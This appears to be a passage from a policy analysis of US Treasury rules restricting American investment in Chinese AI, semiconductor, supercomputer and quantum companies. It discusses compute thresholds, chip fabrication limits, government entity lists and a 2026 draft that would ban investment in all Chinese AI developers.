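In the final rule, Treasury set the general ban at 10^25 operations, the ban for biological models at 10^24 and the reporting requirement at 10^23. On compute alone, investments in the developers of DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 would be reportable. But GLM-5's developer, Z.ai, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List of companies subject to special export restrictions, and the rule bans otherwise reportable deals with companies on that list.

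According to the Treasury, no commenter stated a preference among the three reporting levels. One commenter thought investment restrictions should apply only above 10^26, in which case neither model would have met the compute test. Others asked for a clear rationale and for consistency with other AI policies.

Treasury said it chose 10^23 based on how many publicly known Chinese models the level would cover, though it did not give the number. It described models just above the level as the lower end of the large-scale models released so far. Counting the models covered is a sensible way to set a reporting requirement, whose main purpose is to collect information, but the count is weak evidence of whether those models are dangerous.

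Treasury nevertheless relied on the threshold as evidence of danger when it refused to exempt whole sectors. One commenter had warned about harm to US-Chinese cooperation in healthcare, education and agriculture. Treasury replied that systems above 10^23 operations are "by nature" sophisticated enough to contribute to military or surveillance capabilities. That is hard to believe of every such system, since a large model trained only to recognise crop diseases might exceed the threshold and be of little use to an army.

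Treasury also defended its use of compute as consistent with Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models. Treasury's general ban starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the order's threshold, and its ban for biological models starts at 10^24, ten times the order's threshold.

The compute ban may also cover companies that fine-tune another firm's model. It applies to anyone who "develops" a system trained with more than 10^25 operations, and substantively modifying a model counts as developing it. The wording appears to count the original training as well as the company's own work. Treasury's exemption for in-house fine-tuning also applies to the compute ban, which would make little sense if only the company's own work counted, since hardly anyone uses 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model.

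On that reading, the ban covers investment in a Chinese start-up that fine-tunes and sells Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the model. The start-up itself may have spent only a few thousand dollars on computation, and its main asset is an American model that anyone can download. Americans could still legally invest in the much larger developer of DeepSeek-V3, as long as they reported the investment.

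Treasury recognised that a fixed compute threshold would become outdated. In the proposal, it asked about specialised models that need less compute because their data is better, and about techniques that improve performance without a larger training run. One such technique is chain of thought, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering. Three commenters said the thresholds would probably need updating. Treasury agreed, committed to reviewing them periodically, and said it did not expect to apply new thresholds to past investments.

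Technical progress makes fixed compute thresholds less effective in two ways. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build more dangerous models without reaching the threshold for the ban. As chips become cheaper, more ordinary commercial models exceed the threshold for reporting. Raising the thresholds would reduce the second problem but worsen the first, and lowering them would do the reverse.

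### A ban on all AI developers

According to WilmerHale, Treasury's October 2026 draft would replace the end-use and training-compute tests with a ban on investing in Chinese developers of any "super intelligence system". The system need not be smarter than a human. Wiseman and Tang explain that "superintelligence" is President Trump's favoured term for AI. Rhodium Group reports that the definition covers anything that runs on a model, including software agents, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

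The COINS Act authorises the Treasury Secretary to set technical parameters for both banned and reportable AI, as *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* explains. Treasury could therefore have kept two tiers.

The draft comes close to the sector-wide option that Treasury rejected in 2024 as too costly, but it does not estimate the cost. That option would have covered all AI technologies and products, regardless of their use. The new ban is somewhat narrower because it applies to companies that develop AI rather than everyone in the sector. It would still cover the Hangzhou company if that company sold only to shops. It would also turn reportable investments in companies like DeepSeek and Noematrix into banned ones, unless an exception applied.

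Rhodium Group attributes the change to the speed of AI progress. That is a good reason to drop the compute thresholds, but it doesn't explain why Treasury would drop the end-use test as well. A better argument for dropping that test is that a company's intentions are hard to verify and can change after the investment. A company that sells only to shops this year may sell to the police next year, after its American investors have already helped it.

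Still, a total ban seems crude. Treasury could have banned investment in large models by lowering the compute threshold to 10^23, kept the end-use test for smaller ones, and required reports on the rest. The developer of a small crop-disease model could then still raise American money. Treasury would also keep receiving information about civilian AI deals, whereas a ban leaves few legal deals to learn from. The draft's main advantage is simplicity, because investors would no longer need to estimate compute or guess a developer's plans.

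They would still need to know who counts as a developer. Under the 2024 notes, a company that builds an app on another firm's unmodified model is not covered. If the final version of the new rule lacks a similar limit, a ban on developing anything that runs on a model could cover much of China's software industry, including the maker of the supermarket's stock-control app.

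## Chips, supercomputers and quantum technology

The 2024 rule classifies chip companies by what they make, so investors seldom have to guess at a company's intentions, unlike with AI companies. Its categories follow the steps of chipmaking. Engineers lay out a chip's circuits with specialised design software. A fabrication plant builds the circuits on a wafer of silicon or another semiconductor, using machines from equipment makers. A packaging company then encloses the chip and connects it to other components.

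| Step | Investment banned | Investment reportable |
|---|---|---|
| **Design software** | All | None |
| **Equipment** | Machines for volume fabrication or volume advanced packaging; anything designed exclusively for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits | None |
| **Design** | Chips that reach the performance level in export-control entry 3A090.a; chips designed to run at or below 4.5 kelvin | All other chips |
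| **Fabrication** | Logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or less, or with non-planar transistors; NAND memory with 128 or more layers; DRAM at 18 nanometres or less; chips made from gallium compounds; chips with graphene transistors or carbon nanotubes; chips designed to run at or below 4.5 kelvin | All other chips |
| **Packaging** | Advanced (2.5D and 3D) packaging | All other packaging |

### Where the limits fall

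Treasury proposed no technical threshold for design software or fabrication equipment. Americans therefore may not invest in a Chinese company that makes etching machines for old production lines, but they may invest in the plant that uses the machines if they report it. One reason to treat equipment makers more strictly is that a single maker can supply many plants and apply what it learns to more advanced machines. Treasury argued in the final rule that it may need to restrict investment in technologies "upstream of" those controlled for export.

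The ban on design software may cover more companies than Treasury intended. Chip designers often write some of their own tools, and the rule covers anyone who develops "any" software for designing chips. Treasury's exemption for in-house fine-tuning applies only to AI. On a plain reading, a designer of very simple chips could fall under the ban because its engineers wrote a program to check their layouts.

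For chip design, Treasury used the Commerce Department's definition of the powerful AI chips that need an export licence. In 2024 that definition, entry 3A090.a, covered chips with a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800. This score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 4,992. A chip scoring 1,600 or more could also qualify if its score divided by its area in square millimetres was at least 5.92. This second test prevents designers from avoiding the limit by splitting a powerful processor into several smaller ones.

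The fabrication limits apply to how a plant makes chips, regardless of how the chips perform. For logic chips, which process data, a lower nanometre figure indicates a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. Non-planar transistors rise above the surface of the wafer, which reduces current leakage. NAND is the storage memory in phones and solid-state drives, and DRAM is a computer's working memory.

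Because the design and fabrication tests differ, the companies that design and make the same chip can fall into different tiers. A phone processor made on a 7-nanometre line may fall well short of the performance level in 3A090.a. Investing in its designer would then be reportable, while investing in the plant that makes it would be banned.

The fabrication limits also came from Commerce's rules, but Treasury wrote them out as numbers instead of referring to Commerce's text. In December 2024, a month before the investment rule took effect, Commerce replaced its 18-nanometre test for DRAM with measures of cell size and memory density, but the investment rule kept the old test. The design test refers to 3A090.a, so Commerce's revisions to that entry probably apply to it automatically.

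The bans involving gallium compounds and advanced packaging cover a lot of civilian production. Manufacturers use gallium compounds in military radar, but also in phone chargers. Advanced packaging places chips side by side on a shared base (2.5D) or stacks them (3D). It connects AI processors to fast memory, but manufacturers also stack chips to make image sensors for phone cameras. Neither ban has a performance threshold or an exception for consumer products.

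### Three plants and offices

If an American fund wants to invest in a Chinese company whose plant makes 28-nanometre logic chips for cars, using conventional flat transistors, it may do so but must report the investment. The answer is less certain if the plant uses fully depleted silicon-on-insulator, a process that puts flat transistors on a thin insulated layer of silicon. The rule mentions such chips immediately after the 16/14-nanometre limit, and the wording leaves unclear whether it bans investment in them at every size or only below that limit.

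The second company makes NAND memory with exactly 128 layers, so the fund may not invest. An investment in a company that makes only 96-layer memory would be reportable, but it would be banned if the company added one 128-layer production line, because any amount of covered work is enough.

The third company designs simple controller chips for washing machines and pays an outside plant to make the chips. The fund may invest if it files a report.

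### Companies on government lists

If the Commerce Department then puts the controller designer on its Entity List, the rule would ban any new investment by the fund, even though the company's products have not changed. The fund could keep the shares it already owned, but it could not join the next funding round.

The Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it and does not itself stop Americans from investing in them. Treasury's rule adds that restriction for listed companies that do covered work. It treats several other groups in the same way:

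- companies on Commerce's Military End User List, and organisations that meet its definition of a military intelligence end user;
- people and companies on Treasury's main sanctions list, and companies they own at least half of;
- companies on Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies;
- foreign terrorist organisations designated by the State Department.

One commenter called the provision redundant because some lists already ban dealings with the companies on them. That is largely true of the main sanctions list, but not of the Entity List. The list of Chinese military-industrial companies stops Americans from buying those companies' publicly traded securities, and Treasury's rule extends the restriction to private stakes.

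Several commenters objected that the provision was too broad and conflicted with government decisions under the other programmes. Treasury replied that a listing is evidence of a threat to American interests, and that investing in a listed company poses a particularly acute risk even if the company's covered work would otherwise only make the investment reportable. Treasury kept the provision unchanged.

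The reply is weak when Commerce listed a company for reasons unrelated to chips, such as reselling American goods to Iran. Breaking export rules doesn't make a company's washing-machine controllers more useful to an army. But this part of the rule is the easiest to follow, since an investor can look up most of the names.

### Comments on chips

Commenters argued that the reporting requirement would cover older chips that are widely available and pose little risk. One warned that American chip companies might put compliance ahead of research. The commenters asked Treasury to require reports only for chips subject to export controls.

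Treasury refused and left the reporting categories for chips unchanged. It said that older chips can also contribute to military and surveillance capabilities, and that an investor's help is particularly valuable in an industry where research and production are complex and expensive. The first point is well supported, because investigators have found many ordinary commercial chips in Russian missiles and drones recovered in Ukraine. It justifies collecting information about the industry, but it is weak evidence of whether American investment in a given plant matters.

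Other commenters wanted Treasury to replace the bans on advanced chips with a reporting requirement. One said the bans could stop American companies from diversifying their supply chains by investing in foreign companies with operations in China. Treasury kept the bans and pointed to the rule's exceptions and the national interest exemption.

The supply-chain objection is weaker than it first appears, though it has some force. An American could usually buy a stake in a Malaysian packaging company with a small advanced-packaging plant in China, because the plant would make up too little of the company's business for the rule to apply. If most of the company's business were in China, the investor would need a national interest exemption, which Treasury expects to grant rarely.

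Treasury's only edit to the chip bans themselves was to shorten the phrase that introduces the list of banned fabrication work, which it said did not change the meaning. The narrower definition of "develop", which requires any modification to be "substantive", also applies to design software and equipment, so a company that repairs another firm's etching machine does not count as developing it.

### Supercomputers

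The proposed rule would ban investment in a Chinese company that develops, installs, sells or produces a supercomputer built with advanced chips. The ban would cover machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64 bits per number) or 200 petaflops in single precision (32 bits), within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. With a ten-foot ceiling, a space of that volume would have a floor a little smaller than a basketball court. The volume limit is presumably meant to separate a dense, powerful machine from a large building full of ordinary servers.

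An Nvidia H100 can perform up to about 67 trillion double-precision operations a second, so roughly 1,500 of them would reach the double-precision limit. DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with very little double-precision capacity. Each H800 can perform about 67 trillion single-precision operations a second, so the 2,048 chips have a combined capacity of about 137 petaflops, which is below the single-precision limit. About 3,000 H800s would exceed it.

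The word "installs" could therefore matter to AI companies. A developer that installed 3,000 H800s for its own use would apparently fall under the supercomputer ban, even if its models were small enough to be only reportable under the training-compute test, whereas a company that rented time on the same machine would not be covered by the ban.

The supercomputer test is a poor measure of capacity for AI. Developers now do most training with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a chip designer can reduce a processor's 32-bit and 64-bit performance without making it much worse at training. One commenter proposed a separate ban aimed at computing clusters that could train frontier models, based on their theoretical capacity and on network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. Treasury said it would consider something similar in a future update but needed more time to work out how to avoid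 restricting clusters used for consumer or commercial purposes. It adopted the supercomputer test unchanged after asking for comments on that category in the proposal.

### Quantum technology

A quantum computer calculates using properties of quantum states, such as superposition and entanglement. A sufficiently large and reliable one could break widely used forms of encryption. The rule bans investment in any Chinese company that develops a quantum computer, whatever its size or purpose. It also bans investment in producers of critical components, such as dilution refrigerators, which cool some quantum processors to a fraction of a degree above absolute zero. The ban on chips designed to operate at 4.5 kelvin (about −269°C) or below serves a similar purpose, since such chips can help control these processors.

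One commenter asked Treasury to exclude certain medical and geological applications. Treasury refused, arguing that even incremental improvements in quality and speed would help a country build a code-breaking machine. An exemption based on use would be hard to defend because a general-purpose quantum computer that simulates drug molecules could also run a code-breaking program.

A size threshold would have been more practical. Commerce's export controls of September 2024 start at 34 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and also take error rates into account. Treasury's ban has no minimum size, so it covers even a company that makes only two-qubit desktop machines for classrooms, which an ordinary laptop can simulate.

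Treasury also asked in the proposal how to clarify "critical components" and whether to define the refrigerators and coolers by their performance. The final rule did neither. Physicists and astronomers use the same kinds of cooling equipment, so an investor in a company that sells only to them has to decide whether its products count as components "required to produce a quantum computer".

Quantum sensors measure gravity, magnetic fields or time very precisely, which can help a submarine navigate without satellites or a mining company find ore. The proposed rule bans investment in a company that designs such a sensor for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intends it for such use. The ban applies even if the sensor is also designed for civilian use, such as finding ore. The test for AI is less strict, and investment in a system designed for both military and civilian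 use can be reportable rather than banned.

Treasury presented a similar test for quantum networks as a way to spare civilian work. However, the banned uses include all "secure communications", not only military or government ones, so a network that protects transfers between two commercial banks would be covered. The exception for civilian networks mainly helps companies that build them for other purposes, such as linking scientific instruments.

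The rule has no reporting tier for quantum technology, apparently because Treasury considered every quantum computer an acute threat, which left nothing to report, and wanted to keep civilian sensors and networks out of the rule. But Treasury refused to exempt medical robots and older chips from reporting because it wanted to monitor investment in technology with both civilian and military uses. Civilian quantum sensors fit that description equally well, yet Treasury will receive no reports on them, even though reports could show whether the end-use test draws the line in the right place.

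Treasury adopted all the quantum categories without changing their wording, but, as with chips, the new definition of "develop" narrows them slightly. A laboratory that only maintains a quantum computer it has bought is not developing one.

### The 2026 proposal

The 2024 rule already covers supercomputers as part of the chip sector, so the COINS Act's separate sector for high-performance computing is less of an expansion than it seems. But it does give Treasury a clear basis for covering other powerful computers, including the AI clusters that the commenter proposed in 2024. According to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs*, the act also lets the Secretary set technical parameters for both banned and reportable quantum technology, so Treasury could create the missing reporting tier without new legislation.

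The main change for chip companies that WilmerHale identifies in the October 2026 draft is the addition of the Pentagon's 1260H list and a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies of concern to the set of government lists. For the controller designer, being on the Pentagon's list would have the same effect as being on the Entity List.

This change would probably affect makers of ordinary chips most. Treasury currently receives reports only on chip and AI investments, and the draft would ban AI investments instead of requiring reports on them. Unless the final version adds reporting requirements in other sectors, most of the remaining reports would concern the older and simpler chips that commenters had wanted to exempt.
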